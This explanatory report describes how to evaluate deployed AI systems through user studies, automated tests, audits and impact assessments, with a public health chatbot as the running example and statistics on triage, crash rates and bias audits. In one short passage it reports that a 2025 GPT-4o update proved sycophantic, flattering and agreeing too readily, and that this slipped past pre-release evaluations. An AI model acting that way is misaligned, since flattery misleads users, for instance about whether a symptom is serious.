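# Combining user studies, automated testing and impact assessments to evaluate deployed AI systems

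## Three kinds of evidence about a system in use

A deployed AI system is an AI system in at least partial working use. It includes the model that generates the output, the interface people see, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the tools the model can call (such as web search), and the safeguards that block or alter its answers. Evaluating the system means finding out whom it helps and whom it harms, how much, and how firmly the evidence supports those findings. Evaluators have three kinds of evidence: studies of the system's users, automated tests and audits of the system itself, and assessments of its impact on everyone it affects.

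Consider a free chatbot that answers the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults reported using an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of the people who use AI this way, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Suppose the operator tested the chatbot carefully before launch, on medical exam questions and a few hundred written cases, and it did well.

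### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Real questions differ from test questions, and test sets differ widely from one another. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorts the questions in six health test sets by purpose. Requests to learn about a health topic make up 83% of one set and 3% of another, where more than half the questions come from people checking symptoms. If a chatbot scored well on the first set, its operator would still know very little about how it responds to a parent asking about a child's fever.

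Even a well-chosen test question leaves out information about the person asking it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found 15,555 health conversations in them, and had another language model grade the answers for safety. It rated roughly one conversation in five high-risk. They then gave the grader what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, and it changed its rating to unsafe for that user in about one in four of the conversations it had rated safe. Advice to fast, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone who mentioned an ulcer last month. The exact shares are uncertain, because the donors were paid volunteers and a grader given a list of someone's illnesses may become more cautious. Still, it is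 plausible that the safety of an answer depends on the user's history, which a test case consisting of one question cannot capture.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A tester who asks each question once may see only the good answer.

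Another kind of evidence is how people use the system. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out some of the information the model needed. People's behaviour also changes over months of use, as they learn which phrasing gets a firm answer or stop ringing the nurse line. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists such adaptation among the limits of pre-release testing, along with shifting data and unplanned uses.

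Finally, a system may change after it has passed a test. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding tool in March and April 2026, none of them a new model. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users complained, but at first the company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction about length. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case from the year before, when three infrastructure bugs degraded answers and user reports prompted the investigation. The same could easily happen with a health chatbot,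 where an instruction to shorten replies might remove the sentence about when to call an ambulance.

Pre-release tests are still needed to catch dangerous errors, such as a chatbot recommending adult doses for infants, before they reach the public. But a pass covers only one version of the system on one set of inputs.

### Three ways to look at one chatbot

A **user study** is research that observes, questions or experiments on people who use the system. The operator could interview forty users, survey thousands, or give the chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare what the two halves do when they fall ill. Studies like these pick up what people make of an answer. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India read transcripts of chatbot consultations and repeatedly took advice to rest as inaction rather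 than care. One asked why, without a tablet at the end of it, anyone would take time off work to see a doctor. An accuracy test would have marked the advice correct. (People reading a transcript are not themselves ill, of course, and might react differently with a fever.)

In an **automated test**, software sends inputs to the system, scores its outputs, or both. This includes scoring conversations that real users have already had, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. Software can ask the chatbot ten thousand questions overnight, repeat each one to measure how much the answers vary, and rerun the whole test after every update.

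An **audit** is an examination of a system against a stated criterion, often by someone outside the organisation that runs it. It belongs with automated tests because outside auditors often see only the system's inputs and outputs, so they use the same techniques. *Examining the Black Box*, a guide by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, traces the bias audit, a common form, to field experiments in which researchers sent out identical job applications under different names. An auditor could describe the same chest pain to the chatbot, once as a man and once as a woman. In wider audits, which the institute calls regulatory inspections, auditors may also examine documents and talk to developers.

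An **impact assessment** is a structured, documented judgement of who may gain or lose from a system, how much and how likely, and what to do about it. It covers affected people, meaning everyone whose life the system changes, including those who never use it. One example is a child whose mother asks the chatbot a question on the child's behalf. Among the Nigerian women in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 11% of health conversations concerned a dependent. Patients at a clinic are also affected if the chatbot makes the waiting room more or less crowded.

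Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) interchangeably. Bogen instead sorts the work by how broad a question it addresses and how independent the assessors are. It is sensible to check both when a document is called an audit, since it may only report a single benchmark run in-house.

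For the chatbot, the comparison looks roughly like this. The times and costs are rules of thumb for a modest project.

| | User study | Automated test or audit | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observes** | What people type, understand, decide and do next | The chatbot's answers, to scripted questions or in stored conversations | Existing evidence and testimony about likely gains and losses |
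| **On whom** | A sample of users, usually volunteers | Invented patients, or past users through their records | Everyone affected, including people who never use it |
| **Compared with** | Similar people without the chatbot; in interviews, often nothing | A reference answer, a written rule or an earlier version | Life without the chatbot, as the assessors picture it |
| **Speed** | Weeks to months | Hours once built; weeks or more for a wide audit | Weeks to months, then updates |
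| **Cost** | High per person: recruitment, payment, staff | Low per answer; high for expert reference answers | Mostly staff time and consultation |
| **Harm it would detect** | Users read "see a doctor if it gets worse" as permission to wait | A wrong dose for a child in one answer out of 500 | A clinic closes its phone line, and people without internet access lose out |
| **Harm it would miss** | A dangerous answer too rare for any participant to meet | A correct answer that a frightened user ignores | A fault nobody imagined, such as an update that drops warnings |
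| **Benefit it would detect** | People with chest pain seek help sooner | Accurate answers in a language the local clinic lacks | Easier access to advice in remote areas |
| **Benefit it would miss** | Shorter waits for patients who never use the chatbot | The confidence to raise an embarrassing symptom with a doctor | An unplanned use, such as rehearsing questions before an appointment |

Unlike the other two kinds of evidence, an impact assessment (the last column) need not include any new observations, a difference the table's layout doesn't show. When a team writes one without collecting new data, the assessment's value depends heavily on the tests and studies the team had to draw on.

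### Impact assessment and impact evaluation

An **impact evaluation** uses data to estimate what a system has changed compared with what would have happened without it. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with an impact assessment.

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, in force since April 2020, requires an impact assessment, for example. Officials must complete an online questionnaire about the project's motivation, the stakes of the decisions, the vulnerability of the people affected and the type of technology. Their answers produce a risk level, which determines further requirements, but no one measures the system's effects at any stage.

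In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare call screeners a computed risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. Stanford researchers later evaluated the tool by comparing outcomes before and after its introduction. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's summary, decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less so, with no large or consistent differences across racial groups. These results are estimates of the change under the tool and the policy around it together, and they include the effects of anything else that happened in the county at the time.

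The institute distinguishes the two mainly by timing, with risk assessment before launch and impact evaluation after it. This distinction works poorly for a system already in use, because both can be done on the same day. For the chatbot, a risk assessment might record that people with unusual heart-attack symptoms could delay going to hospital, that this would be serious but uncommon, and that the operator should add a warning. An impact evaluation would compare how long heart-attack patients take to reach hospital in districts with and without the chatbot.

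### Construct, indicator and validity

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the chatbot sends people to emergency care when they need it. That property is a **construct**, the abstract thing an evaluator wants to measure. Because evaluators can't observe it directly, they pick an **indicator**, an observable quantity that stands for it, such as the share of written emergency cases in which the chatbot recommends going to the emergency department at once. **Validity** is how well a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the measurement theorist Messick in treating validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

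In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) applied this indicator to OpenAI's consumer health product. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and collected 960 answers. The product under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the clinicians' standard required.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took that number apart. Only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as their sole correct answer, so the 52% stands for 33 answers out of 64. The test also resembled an exam. The product had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask the patient anything. The researchers put the four cases to six other models (ChatGPT Health was not available in their region) and varied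 the format:

- In the original exam format, the models under-triaged 17% of the time.
- When the cases read like a patient's message and the models replied in free text, the rate was 50%.
- With the patient's message and a forced letter, it was 21%.

Every free-text failure was advice to be seen the same day. The scale had no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders recorded that advice as "within 24–48 hours". In a separate experiment on an asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in its own words.

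The indicator changed even though the patients' danger did not, but with this design we cannot fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how that advice was scored. The 52% figure is decent evidence of how one product performs on a triage exam, but weak evidence of how many real emergencies it would delay. It could overstate or understate that number, and the reanalysis does not show that the product is safe.

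Measurement theory has names for both faults. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the construct, in this case the back-and-forth, although 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient was to check or report. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary with something other than the construct, such as having to answer with a letter. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) treats scoring rules, classifiers and annotation guidelines as measuring instruments whose validity needs checking before anyone relies on the results.

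User studies can just as easily measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes such as speed, which are easy to score but may have little to do with the skill in question. Satisfaction can also mislead, because people may like a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear, such as that a lump is nothing to worry about. Before OpenAI released a 2025 update of GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree, the update's offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

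### What practitioners monitor

Safety evaluation of generative AI started with the model and has been slow to extend to users and society. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, an evaluator would examine whether the system produces falsehoods, whether people believe them, and whether public trust in shared sources suffers. Of the evaluations the team knew of, up to October 2023, most covered capability and few covered human interaction or systemic impact.

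A later stocktaking comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has also piloted a combined evaluation programme, ARIA. For the report numbered NIST AI 800-4, of March 2026, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, one had 26 invited outside specialists, and a large one had 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Alongside this the team built up a review of 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted what people had said, and what the papers contained, into six categories of monitoring. For the health chatbot they would come out like this:

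- **Functionality**: does it still answer correctly?
- **Operational**: is it up, and fast enough, everywhere it runs?
- **Human factors**: do people understand its answers, and are the answers any good to them?
- **Security**: can someone trick or misuse it?
- **Compliance**: does it keep to privacy law and medical-device rules?
- **Large-scale impacts**: does it have properties with wide effects on people's lives?

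The last category is narrower than it looks because Rao and colleagues considered only the system and its immediate components. They left out societal indicators and economic trends, so a change in a region's clinic waiting times would fall outside their scope.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, given this difference and the long list of unsolved problems in that area. The comparison is loose because they counted individual comments from the workshops but counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt from the literature, and the two smaller workshops were by invitation. Still, the result is consistent with the 2023 survey.

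Cost and delay probably explain some of the neglect. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from full human-subjects rules. Another expected only unhappy users to answer automated pop-up surveys.

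## Fixing the questions, comparisons and records before collecting data

User studies are slow and costly, so an evaluation team can afford only a few and has to choose early what it most needs to learn. It also has to start keeping the right records early, because nobody can count last spring's conversations once the operator has deleted the logs. The planning goes roughly in this order:

1. Name the decision the evaluation serves.
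2. Write out the chain from the system's output to what users do, to what happens to them, to how the gains and losses fall across groups.
3. For each link, choose a construct and at least two indicators.
4. Choose the comparison condition, meaning what people would have used or done without the system.
5. Decide which records to keep.

### The decision

Suppose the health chatbot's operator must decide whether the chatbot should keep answering questions about chest pain or pass them all to a nurse. This is narrower than asking whether the chatbot is safe, so the team can work out what to look for. To justify letting the chatbot keep answering, the team would need evidence that people with chest pain who use it reach emergency care at least as soon as they would without it. The team should also write down beforehand how long a delay would make it switch the feature off, because otherwise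 the operator could use almost any result to justify keeping it on.

Teams often start by evaluating whatever worries them most. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that use AI in health, justice and social programmes. Cliniva, a women's health provider, gave users a rough WhatsApp chatbot to see how they reacted before rigorously testing its answers. This order is reasonable when a poor answer does little damage. With chest pain, the biggest worry is a missed emergency, so tests of the answers should come first.

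### The chain from output to outcome

Evaluators of public programmes call such a chain a theory of change. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the UK government, advises evaluators to note the assumptions behind the chain, the strength of the evidence for them, possible unintended effects, and whatever else is changing at the time. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", a workshop in which people assume the project has failed and propose reasons.

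For chest pain, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Construct | Two indicators | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output:** the chatbot advises emergency care when the symptoms call for it | Appropriate urgency | Share of scripted emergencies, each run many times, that get "go now"; the same share in real conversations that clinicians consider emergencies | Automated test, on scripted and stored conversations |
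| **Action:** the user goes | Acting on the advice | What users say they did, two days later; whether they tapped the emergency-call button | User study |
| **Outcome:** treatment starts sooner | Delay to treatment | Hours from first pain to hospital arrival; share of heart-attack patients who arrive too late for the best treatment | Impact evaluation |
| **Distribution:** some groups gain more than others, or lose | Equity of access | Delay by age, language and internet access; waiting times on the nurse line for people who never use the chatbot | Impact assessment to identify the groups, then impact evaluation for each |

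Automated tests can repeat the same emergency a thousand times, but they can't follow anyone to hospital. A user study can follow people there, but hardly any of a few hundred volunteers will have a heart attack during the study, so measuring the outcome link requires hospital records from whole districts. Those records won't show whether a longer delay happened because the chatbot gave bad advice or because users ignored good advice. A team that hopes to multiply the rates along the chain later should also measure each link only among the people who passed the one before.

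The table rests on the unstated assumption that users mention the symptom that matters. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out information the model needed. A team that knows this would add a link for what users type, or at least include vague and incomplete messages among the scripted cases.

Each link needs at least two indicators because any single one can mislead. For users' behaviour, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends one measure from the system's records, one short self-report, and an outside check that the two relate to real outcomes. People who tap the emergency-call button may hang up, and people who say they went to hospital may be giving the answer they think the researcher wants. These errors have different causes, so agreement between the two indicators is stronger evidence than either alone.

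### The comparison condition

Whether the chatbot helps depends on what it replaces. Suppose it gets 80% of users with an emergency to hospital in time, the nurse line gets 90% there, and people without any help manage 60%. (The figures are invented.) If 30% of the chatbot's users would otherwise have called the nurse and 70% would have had no help, then without the chatbot

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

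would have arrived in time. The chatbot adds 11 percentage points overall, if it works equally well for both groups. But the people who gave up the nurse line for it are 10 points worse off. An evaluator who compared the chatbot only with the nurse line would conclude that it does harm, and one who compared it only with no help would put the benefit at 20 points.

Frontier Economics recommends recording what "business as usual" consists of before the system is introduced. If the system is already in use, the team has to reconstruct the earlier situation from call logs, appointment records and, less reliably, people's memories. The comparison can also shift during the study. Many US adults already use AI chatbots for health information, so without the chatbot being studied, they might use another one. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends a new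 impact evaluation once the world, the users or the product have changed enough to justify it.

### Counting incidents without counting opportunities

Exposure is the number of uses, people or decisions in which a failure could have occurred. It is the denominator of a failure rate, and incident counts without it cannot rank systems. Take two invented chatbots whose operators collect reports of missed emergencies:

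| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported missed emergencies | 120 | 45 |
| Conversations | 4,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Reports per million conversations | 30 | 90 |
| Conversations describing an emergency | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 emergencies | 3 | 0.9 |

Chatbot A has more reports than B but only a third of B's rate per conversation. However, B's users are much sicker, so more of its conversations involve an emergency it could miss. Per emergency, A's rate is more than three times B's. The last row is the relevant one for the decision about chest pain, and an operator who logged only total conversations could not calculate it. Even that comparison is fair only if users of both chatbots report the same share of failures, which is unlikely if A has a report button under every answer and B has an email address on its help page.

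Crash counts for automated vehicles are hard to compare without knowing how far the vehicles have driven. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles. In NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covers the first 130 crashes, Waymo was among the three companies that reported the most. Readers could not tell from the count whether Waymo's cars crashed more often per mile or just drove more miles.

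The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) later calculated a crash rate for Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the company's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to get the mileage from Waymo. They also had to make the crashes comparable, because Waymo must report minor bumps that human drivers rarely report to the police. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, explains that they read the crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

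A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles comes to only about 64 crashes, so the results for single cities are less certain. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where it had driven little. TechSpot adds that crashes in the dark made up a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers'. We can't turn those shares into crash rates without knowing how many miles each group drove at night, so we can't tell whether Waymo's cars perform worse in the dark or just drive in the dark more.

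The comparison condition is also disputed. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing robotaxis with that average is sensible for estimating how crashes change when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The study also can't show how Waymo ranks against other robotaxi companies, because those companies don't have to disclose their mileage. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

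### An evaluation contract

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a general mistake in which people collect data to monitor a system or comply with a rule, then interpret it as if it had been designed to compare systems. The paper uses automated driving as its example and examines three data sources that look alike but support different conclusions.

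California's disengagement reports record how often the automated mode switched off or a test driver took over, along with the miles driven, so they can be used to calculate a rate. But companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so one that tests on difficult streets may look worse than one that tests on easy ones. The reports also left out private roads, simulation and some testing outside the state, and California has since changed its reporting rules. NHTSA's crash reports are useful for spotting incidents, but they don't include the total miles driven needed to calculate crash rates. Studies that adjust for exposure, such as Waymo's own analysis of 7.14 million miles without a human driver, come closest to a fair comparison, but their conclusions hold only for the places and conditions they match.

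Lin and colleagues use this to derive five kinds of mismatch between data and claim, and an "evaluation contract" with a requirement to address each one. The contract is a written statement of what must be true before anyone uses operational data to support a claim. The last column applies the contract to the chatbot.

| Mismatch | What the contract must settle | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Construct:** the event counted is not the capability claimed | The capability, and why the measured outcome represents it | Complaints are not missed emergencies |
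| **Exposure:** the opportunities for failure are unknown or differ | The denominator | Conversations that describe an emergency |
| **Domain:** the claim reaches beyond the conditions observed | The users, places and conditions it covers | English-speaking adults, not parents asking about babies |
| **Capture:** systems record failures differently | How events enter the data, and who classifies them | A report button on one chatbot, an email address on another |
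| **Governance:** an interested party controls the evidence | Data access, choice of comparison, transparency and independence | The operator selects the logs that outsiders see |

The last mismatch is the hardest to remove. The operator usually holds the best data on exposure and failures, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Lin and colleagues want to keep operators involved, since excluding them would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible. They propose open definitions and methods, outside audits and independent replication where feasible. They also want developers to plan for evaluation before deployment, because exposure data may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it.

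The contract is a conceptual proposal. The paper does not try it on a real evaluation or give a rule for how much mismatch is too much, but the contract is still useful as a checklist. The IIHS study would meet most of its terms because it has a stated outcome, a denominator, four named cities and a described method for sorting crashes. It would be weakest on governance, since Waymo supplied the mileage. Even a perfect contract would not solve the problem of rare outcomes. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, so data from 50 million miles can reveal little about deaths.

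### Methods for drawing up the plan

Before writing a contract, someone has to work out what matters. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to do this. A team gathers documents, logs and workflow descriptions, and interviews the people who run, use or are subject to the system. It groups their concerns into constructs, then traces how the system's behaviour could lead to each outcome. A language model can help summarise policies and records, but the team usually learns about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff.

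The result is a "Context Brief" that lists the people involved, decision points, constraints, suspected mechanisms and uncertainties. It also links each concern to a construct and candidate indicators, and separates what the team can test on a computer from what it must observe in use.

Holmes and colleagues have tried this only on an invented case, a rail operator with 1,000 employees that uses AI to rank job applicants. One suspected mechanism is that hurried staff trust whoever is at the top of the list. In their brief, they therefore call for data on how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, and note that the company may not record overrides at all. It is much better to discover this before the study. The example is less helpful on measurement, because its table pairs staff questions with broad constructs such as "productivity" and "accountability" and leaves the choice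 of measures for later.

FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, would make different kinds of evidence easier to compare. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people work through realistic tasks with a commercial AI system while software runs scripted conversations on the same tasks. Human-grounded scoring and a language model would both label both sets with the same rubrics. A gap between the panels and the scripts would then point to something in how people use the system, and a gap between the two kinds of scoring would point to the grader. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six families of indicators:

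- usage and reach
- patterns of tasks and interaction, including rework and over-reliance
- access and performance across groups
- signs of risk and harm
- value to the organisation
- longer-term cultural and social effects

Schwartz and Waters report no trial results. Schwartz co-wrote both proposals, so the agreement between them isn't independent support for either. The sandbox also relies on simulated scenarios, and someone pretending to have chest pain isn't frightened. But a team can adopt the shared tasks and rubrics without building the rest.

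The four-level framework has had more practical use. According to the Center for Global Development, it emerged from watching nonprofits build AI products in an accelerator run by the Agency Fund, a funder of such work. The 2026 playbook gives each level a question and a minimum evaluation:

| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Model** | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three rubrics, including a safety measure, on at least 30–50 reference cases with expert review |
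| **2. Product** | Does the product engage and retain users? | Automatic event logs, first-use and repeat-use rates, conversations with users, and a randomised test of an improvement |
| **3. User** | Do users think, feel or act differently? | One behavioural measure, one self-report, an early warning of harm and an outside check |
| **4. Impact** | Do outcomes such as health or income improve? | A study with a comparison group, a large enough sample, controlled versions and cost data |

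Thirty to fifty cases are enough to catch frequent faults. They would usually miss a dangerous answer that comes up once in 500 conversations.

Digital Green has tried the framework on about 1.6 million users of FarmerChat, its advice service for small farmers, in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, whose co-authors include Digital Green's chief executive, reports results for three of the levels. On one crop-advice test, further training raised the model's average recall, the share of correct responses it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5. Dropping a lengthy registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice. Randomised trials for the fourth level are still under way, so there is no evidence yet that farmers are better off. Klinger (2025) describes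 how the current and planned evaluations of another tool, MAIA, map to the levels.

In practice, the levels overlap. Fuletra and You found that users may drop out because of a confusing screen, a weak model or wrong expectations, and small teams rarely try to assign the cause to one level. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medicine and whether their symptoms clear up, and treats both as signs of how well the whole service is working.

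People also disagree about when to run an impact evaluation. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to ask for one too early. IDinsight would first check that the model and product work, then run an impact evaluation to get a baseline, and then use quicker randomised tests as the product changes. IDinsight's order seems better for a system that thousands of people already rely on, because any harm is already happening. The four levels also cover only the product's users, so a team has to separately measure the effects on people who never use it, such as callers who wait longer for a nurse.

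### Records, and how plans fail

The chest-pain plan needs at least these records:

- the number of conversations per day, including those in which nothing went wrong, by topic and urgency
- the exact version of the system behind each conversation
- a code that links a conversation to a later questionnaire, for users who consent
- the user characteristics needed for comparing groups, again with consent
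- the rules for what counts as an incident, with the date of every change

Because health conversations are sensitive, the operator shouldn't keep them indefinitely. It can delete the text after a set period and keep the daily counts, as long as someone has sorted the conversations by urgency first.

Many plans go wrong because the team picks whatever measures the dashboard already shows. FarmerChat users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean interest or confusion. Schwartz and Waters give the example of safety filters that match keywords, which treat "self-harm" in a public health leaflet the same way as in a message from someone in crisis. A system's pass rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it is safe in use.

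Other plans produce two good datasets that the team can't join. Suppose the automated test labels advice as "go now", "today", "this week" or "stay home", while the questionnaire asks whether the chatbot was helpful. The team finds that 5% of emergencies got advice that was too relaxed and that 90% of users say they were satisfied, but it can't tell whether the people who got dangerous advice were among the satisfied ones. The team could have checked this if the questionnaire had asked users what the chatbot told them to do, offered the same four options, and included a conversation code.

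Changing definitions midway causes similar problems. In June 2025 NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles, so a later fall in reports may only reflect the new rule. NHTSA's field for matching several reports of the same crash can also fail when details such as the vehicle's identification number are missing.

The version record is perhaps the easiest to neglect. NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep the version of their automation software confidential, and when they do, outsiders can't link a crash to a particular release. A chatbot's operator can see its own versions but may log only the model's name. None of the three changes that made Anthropic's coding tool worse would have shown up in such a log, so the record should also cover the standing instructions, settings, tools, safeguards and interface.

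For an impact evaluation, the Center for Global Development recommends testing a single frozen version of the system or a small number of labelled versions. Freezing makes the result easier to interpret but keeps users on a version with known faults. If a team finds halfway through that a chatbot misses heart attacks in women, the team should fix the fault at once, log the date and analyse the two periods separately.

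## Testing the live system with scripted inputs and simulated users

A team can usually collect evidence from automated tests first, because they don't require recruiting participants. For the decision about chest pain, these tests cover the first step, the chatbot's advice. The team should test the chatbot the public actually uses, with its standing instructions and safeguards in place. Testing the model alone would not show, for example, the effect of an instruction to keep answers short.

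### Running the test

1. Draw a random sample of stored conversations about chest pain, remove identifying details, and have clinicians decide how urgent each one is. Keep the spelling mistakes and the missing information.
2. Add stress cases that a random sample rarely contains, such as a heart attack with jaw pain as the only symptom, or a user who insists it is indigestion. Report these separately, because otherwise the overall pass rate depends on how many hard cases the team chose to write.
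3. Send each input many times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Score the answers with a fixed rule or a model grader, which is a language model that labels or scores another system's outputs. Have clinicians check a sample of the labels.
5. Report each rate with an interval.
6. Rerun the test after every update and also on a fixed schedule, in case something changed that nobody announced.

The number of times to run each test case depends on how rare a failure the team wants to catch. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 500 runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. That is 96% for 20 runs and falls below 5% at about 1,500. Few teams can run every case 1,500 times, so most repeats should go to cases where a bad answer could kill someone.

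Repeating cases is no substitute for adding new ones. Suppose the team runs 100 cases ten times each and the chatbot gets 90% of the 1,000 answers right. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval is about 88% to 92%. But if the chatbot gets 90 cases right every time and 10 wrong every time, the repeats add no information, and the interval is about 84% to 96%. The cluster bootstrap accounts for this by redrawing whole cases at random, keeping all the answers to a case together. It does this thousands of times and recalculates the rate each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

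Small changes between versions are hard to detect. With 300 independent answers per version, the margin of error on a fall from 90% to 87% is about five points either way, so a drop like the 3% that Anthropic eventually found in its coding tool could easily go unnoticed. Sending the same cases to both versions helps, because differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. It is sensible to keep a fixed core of cases for this comparison and refresh the rest from recent conversations.

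### Fixed prompts and matched pairs

The simplest input is a fixed prompt, which has the same wording every time. Fixed prompts are good for comparing versions of a chatbot, but their wording can't change to answer the chatbot's questions.

A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in a protected trait such as sex or race. In an invented example, the team writes 1,000 descriptions of chest pain and sends each one to the chatbot twice, once as a man and once as a woman. The chatbot tells both to go to hospital now in 900 pairs, only the man in 60, only the woman in 30, and neither in 10. It therefore gives this advice to 96% of the men and 93% of the women.

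The chatbot's answers vary randomly, so some pairs would differ even if sex had no effect. This variation should split the 90 differing pairs about evenly. A split as uneven as 60 to 30 would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tests, so the difference is probably real.

The cause of a difference in answers is harder to identify, because a first name can suggest someone's class or age as well as their sex. Different advice may also be medically justified for some symptoms, so clinicians should decide beforehand which pairs ought to get the same answer.

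### A bias audit in numbers

Auditors of hiring software often work from the results of real applicants instead of matched pairs. They calculate a selection rate for each group, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's **impact ratio** is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Here is an invented audit:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
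|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 400 | 128 | 32% | 1.00 |
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 450 | 117 | 26% | 0.81 |
| Black | 500 | 120 | 24% | 0.75 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.63 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. The last two groups in the table have ratios below 0.8.

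The result for Black applicants is more certain than the one for Pacific Islander applicants. An approximate 95% interval for the Black applicants' ratio is 0.61 to 0.93, so the tool fairly clearly selects them at a lower rate than Asian applicants, but it is less clear that the true ratio is below 0.8. For the ten Pacific Islander applicants, the interval is roughly 0.2 to 2, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. Selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to 0.94, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.31.

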